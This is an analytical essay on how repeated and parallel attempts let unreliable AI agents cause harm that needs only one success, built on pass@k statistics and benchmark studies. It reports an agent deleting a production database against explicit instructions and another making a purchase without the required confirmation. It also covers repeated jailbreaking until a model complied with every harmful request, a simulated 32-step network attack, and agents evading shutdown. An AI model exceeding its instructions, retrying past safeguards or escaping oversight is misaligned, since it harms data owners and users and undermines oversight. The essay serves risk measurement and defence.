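# When one success is enough: repeated and parallel attempts by AI agents and the reliability that harm requires

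## The claim that one success is enough

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs, filling in web forms and sending messages. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Researchers judge agents largely by how often they finish the tasks they start, and for ordinary work the success rate has to be high. An assistant that books the right flight half the time saves a traveller little work, because the traveller must check every booking and redo half of them.

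The claim that one success is enough means that, for some harms, a success rate far too low for useful work is high enough to be dangerous. Suppose an agent manages to wipe a company's records once in a hundred tries. An employee who succeeded that rarely would be useless, but if the agent can try a thousand times, it should succeed about ten times on average, and a single success destroys the records. The claim assumes that failed attempts have only minor consequences, that the agent can keep trying, and that the harm is complete once a try succeeds.

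The reliability that useful work requires depends on who checks the result. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan introducing their research on agent reliability, puts the requirement for unsupervised work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives 98% or more for tasks where errors matter a great deal and the output is hard to verify. The requirement is much lower when a person reviews everything. One commentator, in a passage that appears with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from the newsletter of the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, considers a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. The commentator describes it as transformative for a researcher who keeps the good results and throws away the rest, but disastrous for a firm that sends the output straight to customers.

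So useful work can also rely on occasional successes, provided that somebody can easily tell them from the failures. The flight booker and the record wiper differ in the consequences of a failed attempt, and usefulness matters less to the distinction than it first appears. An attacker who does not care about the damage his failures cause is in much the same position as the researcher who discards bad drafts.

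### Terms

The argument turns on a few words that everyday speech uses loosely.

An *agent* is an AI system that acts on its own to complete a task. OpenAI's Operator, which could shop online for its user, is an example.

An *attempt* is one agent's try at a task, from the start until the agent succeeds, fails or stops. For example, one run of a booking agent is one attempt, whether it ends in a ticket or an error message.

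The *per-attempt success rate* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that books the right flight in 50 runs out of 100 has a rate of about 50%.

A *harmful event* is a harm that is complete once it has happened. Publishing stolen medical files is one, because nobody can make readers forget what they read.

A *maintained state* is a harmful condition that lasts only while something keeps it going. For example, copies of an agent can run unnoticed on someone's servers until the owner finds them and switches them off.

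An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, explains that a time horizon expresses the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also has more than one horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, stresses that the figure depends strongly on the required success rate, so the choice of 50%, 80% or some much lower rate affects which tasks look within reach.

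The line between an event and a state is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it can depend on how the victims prepared. Deleting a company's data does permanent harm if the company has no backup, but is only an annoyance if it has a good one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe two accidents that illustrate the range. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. Some months earlier, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

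In both cases, the harm was an unintended by-product of useful work going wrong. This is a second way for rare outcomes to matter, because an agent that does its job almost every time will still cause a bad accident somewhere if enough people run it often enough. The same problem has existed in aviation for decades, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the industry's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Scholars at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) classify unreliable behaviour as a security vulnerability even when there is no adversary.

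### Brighton, 1984

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and much of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party's annual conference. The bomb killed five people and injured more than thirty, but Thatcher was unhurt. The IRA claimed responsibility later that morning. Its statement, as reproduced by the Irish news site The Journal, conceded that it had been unlucky that day, then added, "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always."

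The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* and the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) confirm the wording, with only the punctuation differing. Both also print what came next, an assurance that there would be no war if Ireland had peace. That ending shows that the IRA, having just failed to kill its main target, was using the prospect of further attempts to turn the failure into pressure on the British government.

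The statement is therefore weak evidence about the odds. It includes no estimate of how likely any one attack was to succeed or how many attacks the group could mount. Unlimited time to try does not guarantee success, and the IRA never killed Thatcher.

The Brighton bombing also shows that an attack can be judged a failure and still do serious harm. The Irish Examiner considers the operation arguably a bungled failure from the IRA's point of view, apart from its value as a warning. But it killed five people, and Thatcher wrote that the events meant going very slow on the talks then under way with the Irish government, if not stopping them. Counting only the attempts that reach the attacker's goal leaves out the damage done by the others.

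### The attacker's maxim and the intruder's

Computer security has its own version, the defender's dilemma, which holds that an attacker needs to succeed only once while the defender has to succeed every time. Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions, explains the reasoning in a 2009 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. An organisation has many machines, the intruder needs to exploit only one of them, and in most networks access to one machine soon leads to access to the rest. The logic is the same as in the IRA's case, except that the attempts are spread over many targets instead of over time.

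Bejtlich quotes the maxim and argues for a counterpart, that the defender needs to detect only one sign of an intruder's presence to begin a response. Even a single compromised machine offers a variety of signs, and an intrusion that spreads to more machines produces more of them, so larger incidents are more likely to be noticed. He calls this the intruder's dilemma. He acknowledges that detection depends on how much of the network the defenders can observe, which the security team often can't control because other departments own the computers.

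Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, written by someone who builds detection systems for a living, more bluntly calls the defender's dilemma flawed and attributes its popularity to people who have never investigated an incident. It argues that the maxim misrepresents attacks, which proceed through a series of stages, so a defender who watches the early stages can stop an attack well before it does any damage.

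The two maxims conflict less than their names suggest. An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed (the defender's dilemma) but has to escape notice at every moment of that attempt (the intruder's dilemma), so both can be true of the same network. Which matters more depends on how long a successful attempt has to stay hidden, a question Bejtlich addressed a month later in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009). He wrote that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever, though they become harder to detect as they stay for less time and steal less data. He regarded shorter stays and smaller thefts as good news for the defence. That is mostly right for theft, since a thief in a hurry takes less, but it is much less comforting for a deletion or a leak, where the attacker may need only a few minutes.

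### The argument applied to AI agents

Software makes repeated attempts easier for the side that needs only one success. The IRA had to find, hide and risk people for every attack, whereas someone with access to an AI agent can restart a failed task from the same point or run many copies of the agent at once. Unreliability also hinders defenders more than attackers. A hospital or a power company cannot rely on a system that fails a third of the time for its defence, but an attacker who loses nothing from a failed run can use the same system.

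The argument in this form has no acknowledged author, but published work contains most of its parts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) come close to it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon. They explain that they chose to forecast the arrival of agents able to do a month's work because they could not rule out that such a system, "even at 50% reliability", would be transformative, possibly with the ability to cause catastrophic harm. This is a caution rather than a finding, and they do not mention retries there. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that many real tasks demand very high reliability and that their test set contains too few such tasks.

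Some safety researchers also build this argument into their scoring. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a test of whether attackers can turn computer-operating agents against their users, ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. It also reported stricter counts, for attacks that worked at least twice and for those that worked all three times, but used the lenient rule for its main results. Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents' outcomes were by running agents based on 14 models five times on each task. Agents often failed on a repeat of a task that they had shown they could solve, and consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. This inconsistency is a defect for a business but closer to an advantage for someone who needs only one success, because an agent with variable results may succeed on a later try, while a perfectly consistent agent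 that failed the first time would keep failing.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability lags behind capability, that this gap will hold back deployment unless developers work on reliability directly, and that it may be one reason why agents have not yet disrupted the labour market. Their argument does not imply that unreliable agents are harmless. They deliberately define "safety" narrowly, as bounded harm when a failure occurs, and set questions of alignment aside. The remark about 16-hour tasks in Marcus's newsletter is a good reason to doubt that an agent with a 50% success rate will soon replace employees, but it is little evidence of what a malicious user could do with one.

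### Three replies

The more serious objections are to the claim's assumptions. One is that failed attempts use up money and computing time, leave traces, and may alert the defenders. The police caught the man who planted the Brighton bomb, and he went to prison. If each failure carries some chance of exposure, an agent that needs a hundred tries faces that chance about a hundred times, and its low success rate becomes a handicap again. This objection may be decisive when the target is an organisation that keeps good records and reads them, but as Bejtlich conceded, many defenders cannot see enough of their own systems.

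Another reply is that some attempts cannot be repeated. The claim depends on a thousand tries under the same conditions, but a try often changes the conditions. A hotel is no longer unsuspecting after the first attempt. A fraudster whose story falls apart cannot tell it to the same bank manager the next morning, and a company that spots a break-in closes the gap that let the intruder through. An attacker who will settle for any victim can move on to targets that have not heard the news. But that does not help an attacker who wants one particular victim, or whose plan would put everybody on guard the first time it failed.

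The final reply concerns harms that require continued success. Destroying a database takes one success, but a hidden group of agents has to keep finding computers to run on and keep avoiding discovery, and a single lapse may end it. In the terms of the IRA's sentence, the agents have to be lucky always and the people searching for them only once. This matters for loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". If staying out of control takes continual effort, an agent that succeeds half the time is poorly equipped for it. The protection is only partial, though, because a group that survives for a week before someone shuts it down could cause irreversible harm in that time.

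## How retries turn a low success rate into a likely success

The ten successes in a thousand tries from the record-wiping example are only an average, not the chance that at least one try succeeds. Researchers who test agents have a standard measure of that chance, pass@k (read "pass at k"), which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A related measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

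*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) gives the example of an agent that changes flight bookings and gets 70% of requests right. If it makes three attempts at a booking, the chance that at least one is right is 97%. The chance that it gets three requests in a row right is 34%.

### The formulas

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of the next. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with chance (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one of them succeeds, so:

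pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For all k attempts to succeed, an event with chance p has to happen k times running:

pass^k = p^k

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the statistics of agent reliability, derives both formulas from the same per-attempt success rate. It concludes that disagreements about the two measures are usually about which one to report, not how reliable the agent is.

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | pass^10 |
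|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 5 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 29 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% | 299 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 | 1 in 10^30 |

An agent with a 1% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand attempts, even though it has no realistic chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

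An agent needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that all k attempts fail has to fall to 5%, so (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is very nearly −3, and for small p the denominator is very nearly −p. The rule overshoots slightly at high success rates (it gives 6 attempts at 50%, where 5 are enough) and is almost exact below 10%. Doubling the number of attempts squares the chance that they all fail, so if 29 attempts leave a 5% chance of total failure, 58 leave about 0.2%.

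The same rule limits what a safety test can rule out. An agent with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten straight failures don't show that it cannot do the task. Even after a hundred straight failures, the success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which is reassuring if an attacker can try only twice but much less so if he can try a hundred times.

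For a defender, pass@k quantifies the IRA's remark that it only had to be lucky once. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of stopping 100 independent attempts in a row.

### Where the measures came from

Pass@k grew out of research on programs that write code, where it is easy to try again and a computer can check the result. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line outline of a program in loose language, into working code. The system's top-ranked translation was correct 25.6% of the time. When the system could search through alternatives, compiling up to 100 programs and checking them against test cases, its success rate rose to 44.7%. Error messages guided the search, so these were not 100 independent attempts, but like pass@k, the result measures how often a system succeeds within a fixed number of tries.

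In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) credit pass@k to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model.

Pass^k came three years later, from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the customer-service company Sierra. Their test, *τ-bench*, has an agent serve customers of an imaginary shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. They argued that pass@k suits tasks like coding, where good checks exist and the aim is to discover a solution, whereas customer service needs consistency. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but could complete only about 25% of them eight times out of eight.

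To estimate either measure, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. Pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%, and a pass@5 of 100%, because every group of five runs includes at least three successes. The researchers then average over all the tasks in the test.

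### How large the gap is in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology made the most extensive measurements of the gap. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, with automated tests to check each fix. They ran three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two randomness settings. Ten runs of each combination on all 500 problems produced 60,000 attempts.

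DeepSWE-preview, a model trained specifically for coding, solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt with one scaffold. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Mistral's Devstral-2, a stronger model, scored 63.5% on a single attempt with the other scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Across all combinations, the largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 percentage points. The paper's introduction presents that figure as the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be much larger, as with DeepSWE-preview, where it is 37.4 points.

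In the same study, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same problem were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words). Then one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the broader search led to a correct fix. The randomness setting was zero, so the model should in theory have produced the same text both times. But small differences in how the hardware and software process a request can make two runs diverge, and everything a model writes afterwards depends on what it has already written. So someone who wants a different result often only has to run the agent again.

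The three models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026. The ICML 2026 version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues again used five runs per task, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k "substantial across all models".

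Their main measure, outcome consistency, differs from both. For each task they take the observed success rate, double it, subtract one and square the result. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so a high score can mean that an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so scores from that version need some caution. They also report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

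The measured gaps are large, but they are much smaller than the formulas suggest if one simply plugs in a model's average score:

| Agent | Average success on one attempt | Measure | Formula applied to the average | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | pass^8 | 2% | about 25% | Yao and colleagues |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | pass@5 | 88% | 52.9% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
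| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | pass^5 | 0.5% | 15.5% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | pass@5 | 99% | 76.2% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | pass^5 | 10% | 49.1% | Bjarnason and colleagues |

The formulas require the success rate on a single task, but a benchmark average mixes tasks that an agent nearly always completes with tasks that it nearly always fails. With a 63.5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, Devstral-2 would have solved almost all of them within five attempts, but it failed to solve about a quarter. Using an average benchmark score to calculate the odds of success after many retries therefore usually gives too high a number.

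### Errors within a single attempt

Many tasks succeed only if every step goes right, and the pass^k formula applies to them too, with k as the number of steps instead of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes twenty steps without an error only 12% of the time, because 0.9^20 = 0.12. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Even a small error rate per step therefore greatly lowers the chance of completing a long task, which is the main reason to expect unreliable agents to fail at ambitious work.

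Retries can largely make up for a low success rate. An agent with a 12% chance of completing all twenty steps needs about 24 attempts from the beginning for a 95% chance of at least one success. This takes far less work if the agent can notice a failed step and repeat only that one.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success falls as tasks get longer. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. They ran each model three times on each task under each of two scaffolds and collected 23,392 attempts. With the standard scaffold, average success on one attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and 50.5% on the two middle groups, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest.

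Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so with independent errors it should complete about 33% of tasks four times as long (0.758^4). It completed 22.2%. But if one repeats the calculation with the paper's success rates for the other nine models, eight did better than predicted, some only narrowly. On the medium-length tasks, which the calculation assumes are twice as long as the short ones, about half the models fell short of the prediction.

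Their explanation for the rapid decline is that errors cluster, because an agent that makes a wrong assumption tends to stick with it. This may well be true, but clustering alone would make success decline more slowly. If the same number of errors fall in fewer attempts, more attempts are free of errors and succeed. A simpler explanation is that long tasks have harder steps as well as more of them.

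The study's better evidence for compounding is its comparison of document and programming tasks. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The models' scores, which include partial credit for unfinished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. The number of steps an agent has to take seems to matter more than the time a person would need.

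### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A test by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, involves both compounding and retries. It uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. In May AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

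The formulas suit these results better than they suit benchmark averages, because every attempt was at the same task.

| Per-attempt success rate | pass@3 | pass@5 | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (April) | 66% | 83% | 9 | 2.7% |
| 60% (May) | 94% | 99% | 4 | 22% |

A user who needed all three of three attempts to succeed gained far more from the newer checkpoint than one who needed a single success. An attacker willing to make nine attempts already had a 95% chance of at least one success in April, and the improvement cut the number of attempts needed for that chance from nine to four.

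If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing the attack would mean a success rate of about 96.3% on each step, and a 60% chance would mean about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore have doubled the success rate of the whole attack. But the steps are probably not equally hard. The seven unsuccessful attempts in April completed about 18 steps on average, compared with the 12 or so expected if they were, so the main obstacles probably come later in the attack.

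Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%, so a 95% chance of at least one success could take anywhere from 3 to 44 attempts. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference between April and May could be luck, although the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The simulation is also easier to attack than most real networks. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

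### Brooker's objection

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k makes bad agents look good. He compares such an agent to a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one particular number. The die passes only 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%, which would be impressive for an agent. Brooker calls the measure exponentially forgiving because some fairly small value of k will make almost anything look good. He says people who use agents are much less patient and consider an agent that works once in ten tries a piece of junk. Their work also usually involves several steps that all have to succeed, so he thinks pass^k describes their experience better.

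The objection holds for customer service and other work where the person relying on the agent makes a request once and can't easily tell a good result from a bad one. It also holds for product comparisons in which the seller chooses k. Brooker allows exceptions for simple tasks with reliable checks and no person in the loop, where a steady increase in cost brings an exponential improvement in the success rate. A programmer who runs an agent five times overnight and keeps whichever version passes the tests gets the benefit that pass@5 measures, as long as the tests are good.

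Brooker does not discuss deliberate harm, which reverses the conclusion of his example. If rolling that one number deletes a hospital's records, and someone can roll the die a hundred times, the chance of deletion is 99.4%, and the 5% chance per roll badly understates the danger.

His complaint about the choice of k still applies to warnings about risk, because a large enough k makes any agent look dangerous as well as competent. A high pass@k is therefore informative only if there is reason to think somebody could make that many attempts under similar conditions. Assuming nine attempts at AISI's simulation is easy to justify, since AISI made ten. Assuming three thousand attempts at a task with a 0.1% success rate would need a separate argument about money, time and what the target does in the meantime.

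## Why attempts by the same system tend to fail together

Even with unlimited money and an unsuspecting target, many attempts may achieve little. Attempts by the same agent often fail for the same reason, such as a fact missing from the model's training or a wrong approach that the agent nearly always takes. Because of this correlated failure, extra attempts help much less than the retry formula predicts. This is why Devstral-2 solved far fewer problems in five attempts than the formula predicted from its average score.

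### GPT-5 near its limit

METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose there are 90 such tasks, 30 of each kind, and the agent has a 50% chance on each of the mixed ones. If it tries every task once, it completes about 45, or 50%. According to the retry formula, a 50% success rate would make success on any task almost certain within 100 attempts. But 100 attempts at each task would complete the 30 easy ones, almost certainly the 30 mixed ones, and none of the others, and further attempts could never raise the total above 60.

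If somebody picks one of the 90 tasks at random and the agent fails it, the chance that its next attempt at that task succeeds drops from 50% to 17%. After a second failure, it is 10%. The chance drops because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent cannot do, not because the agent has become worse.

The limit of two thirds holds only if the agent has no chance on the hardest tasks. METR runs each task only six times, which is too few to show this, because an agent with a 1% chance of success would fail all six runs 94% of the time. The table compares the two possibilities.

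| Attempts at each task | Formula applied to the 50% average | Tasks completed if the hardest third are impossible | Tasks completed if the agent has a 1% chance on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 67% | 88% |

The last two columns are almost identical at five attempts but differ by 21 points at a hundred. Tests with only a few runs per task are therefore a poor guide to what someone with hundreds of attempts could do.

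### The formula for a spread of success rates

The correct calculation applies the retry formula to each task separately and then averages the results:

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

Here E means the average over all the tasks, each with its own success rate p. Averaging the success rates before applying the formula gives an equal or higher answer, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. Extra attempts at an easy task add little and cannot make up for failures on hard tasks. The curve for pass^k steepens as p rises, so averaging first makes consistent success look rarer than it is. These two effects explain the direction of every gap between formula and measurement in the earlier benchmark results.

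For two attempts the correction is simple. If m is the average success rate and V is its variance (the average squared distance from m), then:

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − V

In the METR example, m is 1/2 and V is 1/6, so the chance of at least one success in two attempts falls from 75% to 58%. The attempts at any one task can still be independent, in which case they are correlated only for someone who does not know which kind of task the agent is facing.

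### Ten thousand attempts at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how many more problems a model could solve through repeated attempts alone. They gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four collections, which covered school-level mathematics, harder mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. A fifth collection, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real software problems from GitHub. Each attempt at these was a complete run of a coding agent, so the team stopped at 250 per problem. All attempts at a problem used the same prompt, and none had access to the results of another.

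The coding agent, built on a DeepSeek model, solved 15.9% of the GitHub problems on a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best published single-attempt result at the time was 43%. The smaller Llama model solved 82.9% of the harder mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. On the programming contests, Google's small Gemma-2B model improved from 0.02% to 7.1% with repeated attempts. These models are far behind those of 2026, but the rate at which repetition helped is still informative.

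Repetition did not always help. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. The larger Llama model failed 10,000 times on one school-level problem because the answer key was wrong.

Where success did keep rising, each further gain usually took several times as many attempts as the one before. Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the success rate roughly followed a power of the number of attempts, although the formal proofs fitted this pattern poorly.

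### Why the share still unsolved falls so slowly

The result looks puzzling, because on a single problem the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt, and this exponential decline is eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle by looking at problems one at a time. They used records of the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and another team's records of repeated attempts to get several chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests.

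The failure rate on each individual problem or request did decline exponentially with more attempts. Only the average declined more slowly, because a small fraction of problems had extremely low success rates and made up a growing share of the unsolved problems as the model solved the easier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

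The Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability, can model how the success probability p varies across tasks. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). With a smaller α, more tasks have a success probability close to zero.

A task with success rate p is still unsolved after n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by that factor gives another Beta distribution, with β + n in place of β. The chance that the next attempt succeeds on a task that has already defeated n attempts is therefore α/(α + β + n), which keeps falling as failures accumulate. To find the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts, multiply together the chances of failing each time:

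S(k) = [1 − α/(α + β)] × [1 − α/(α + β + 1)] × … × [1 − α/(α + β + k − 1)]

For large n, each factor is close to 1 − α/n. The logarithm of the product is then roughly −α × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), apart from a constant, and that sum grows like ln k. So for large k:

S(k) ≈ C × k^(−α)

where C depends on α and β but not on k. In the simplest case, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 (α = β = 1), the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). It is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99.

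*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the exponent α from Brown's coding-agent runs at 0.12, after leaving out 34 problems with unreliable tests, compared with 0.34 for a small Llama model on short programming exercises. The following comparison uses a Beta distribution with α = 0.12 and a mean of 15.9%, which makes β about 0.63.

| Attempts per problem | Measured by Brown and colleagues | Formula applied to the average | Beta distribution |
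|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 58% | 29% |
| 250 | 56% | over 99.99% | 56% |

The close match is partly circular, because the exponent comes from the same runs, but it shows that a spread of success rates can account for nearly the whole gap. With this spread, if 250 attempts at a problem have failed, the next has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of solving it. Halving the share of unsolved problems would take about 320 times as many attempts. If every problem had the same 15.9% success rate, four more attempts would always be enough to halve that share.

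### One particular target or any target

When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite, because a few problems take so many attempts that the average keeps growing as more problems are counted. Someone who finishes each problem before starting the next will get stuck on one of these. Meir and colleagues proved that with independent attempts and no advance knowledge of difficulty, the best policy is to try each problem once, then repeat with the unsolved ones. They simulated both policies by reshuffling the recorded coding-agent runs. Solving a tenth of the problems took 6,448 attempts when working on one problem at a time and 182 when cycling through them.

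Correlated failure is therefore an obstacle to an attacker who wants one particular victim, but a much smaller one to an attacker who will settle for any. In the METR example, the first attacker has about a one in three chance of picking a task that the agent cannot do, while the second can abandon such a task after a few tries and move on to another.

Some sets of tasks include none that are nearly impossible. In the records Schaeffer and colleagues studied, attackers eventually got Meta's Llama 3 8B model to comply with every harmful request. Because there were no very hard requests to slow the average, the overall success rate rose faster than a power law. If every request occasionally gets past a safeguard, the safeguard is much closer to the case the simple formula describes, and a persistent user will probably succeed.

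Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may produce power laws partly because their designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers are more likely to be interested in results with a neat pattern. We may therefore learn little from the exponents measured on benchmarks about real targets, which nobody selected to be a balanced test.

### An unlikely success or a task that may be impossible

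A 1% chance of success can mean two things. An agent may succeed by luck about once in a hundred attempts, in which case 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Or there may be a 1% chance that the agent's method works at all, and if it does, it works every time. Then the chance of at least one success is 1% no matter how many attempts the agent makes.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce one success on average, whether the attempts are independent or the method either always works or never does. In the second case, there is a 1% chance of 100 successes and a 99% chance of none. Correlated failure therefore makes a harm less likely if one success is enough to cause it, but it doesn't reduce the expected damage from harms that grow with every success.

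Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. If z is the probability that a task is impossible for a particular agent, pass@k cannot exceed 1 − z. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can do a task and that, if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts then have a 33% chance of at least one success. The simple formula gives 65% because it assumes the task is possible. Ten failures should lower the person's confidence that the task is possible from 50% to 26%, and 29 failures should lower it to under 5%.

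Even 10,000 failures can't prove that a task is impossible, which matters to a company whose model handles millions of requests a day.

Forecasting methods have to assume something about how attempts fail together. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures on each problem, and predicted results for up to 1,000 attempts from much smaller samples. Their predictions were closer to the measured results than those of earlier methods, one of which extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

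Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a fixed success rate above zero, so with enough attempts the model would be marked correct on all of them, even one with a wrong answer key. They acknowledge that their data could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for far more attempts than the study tested.

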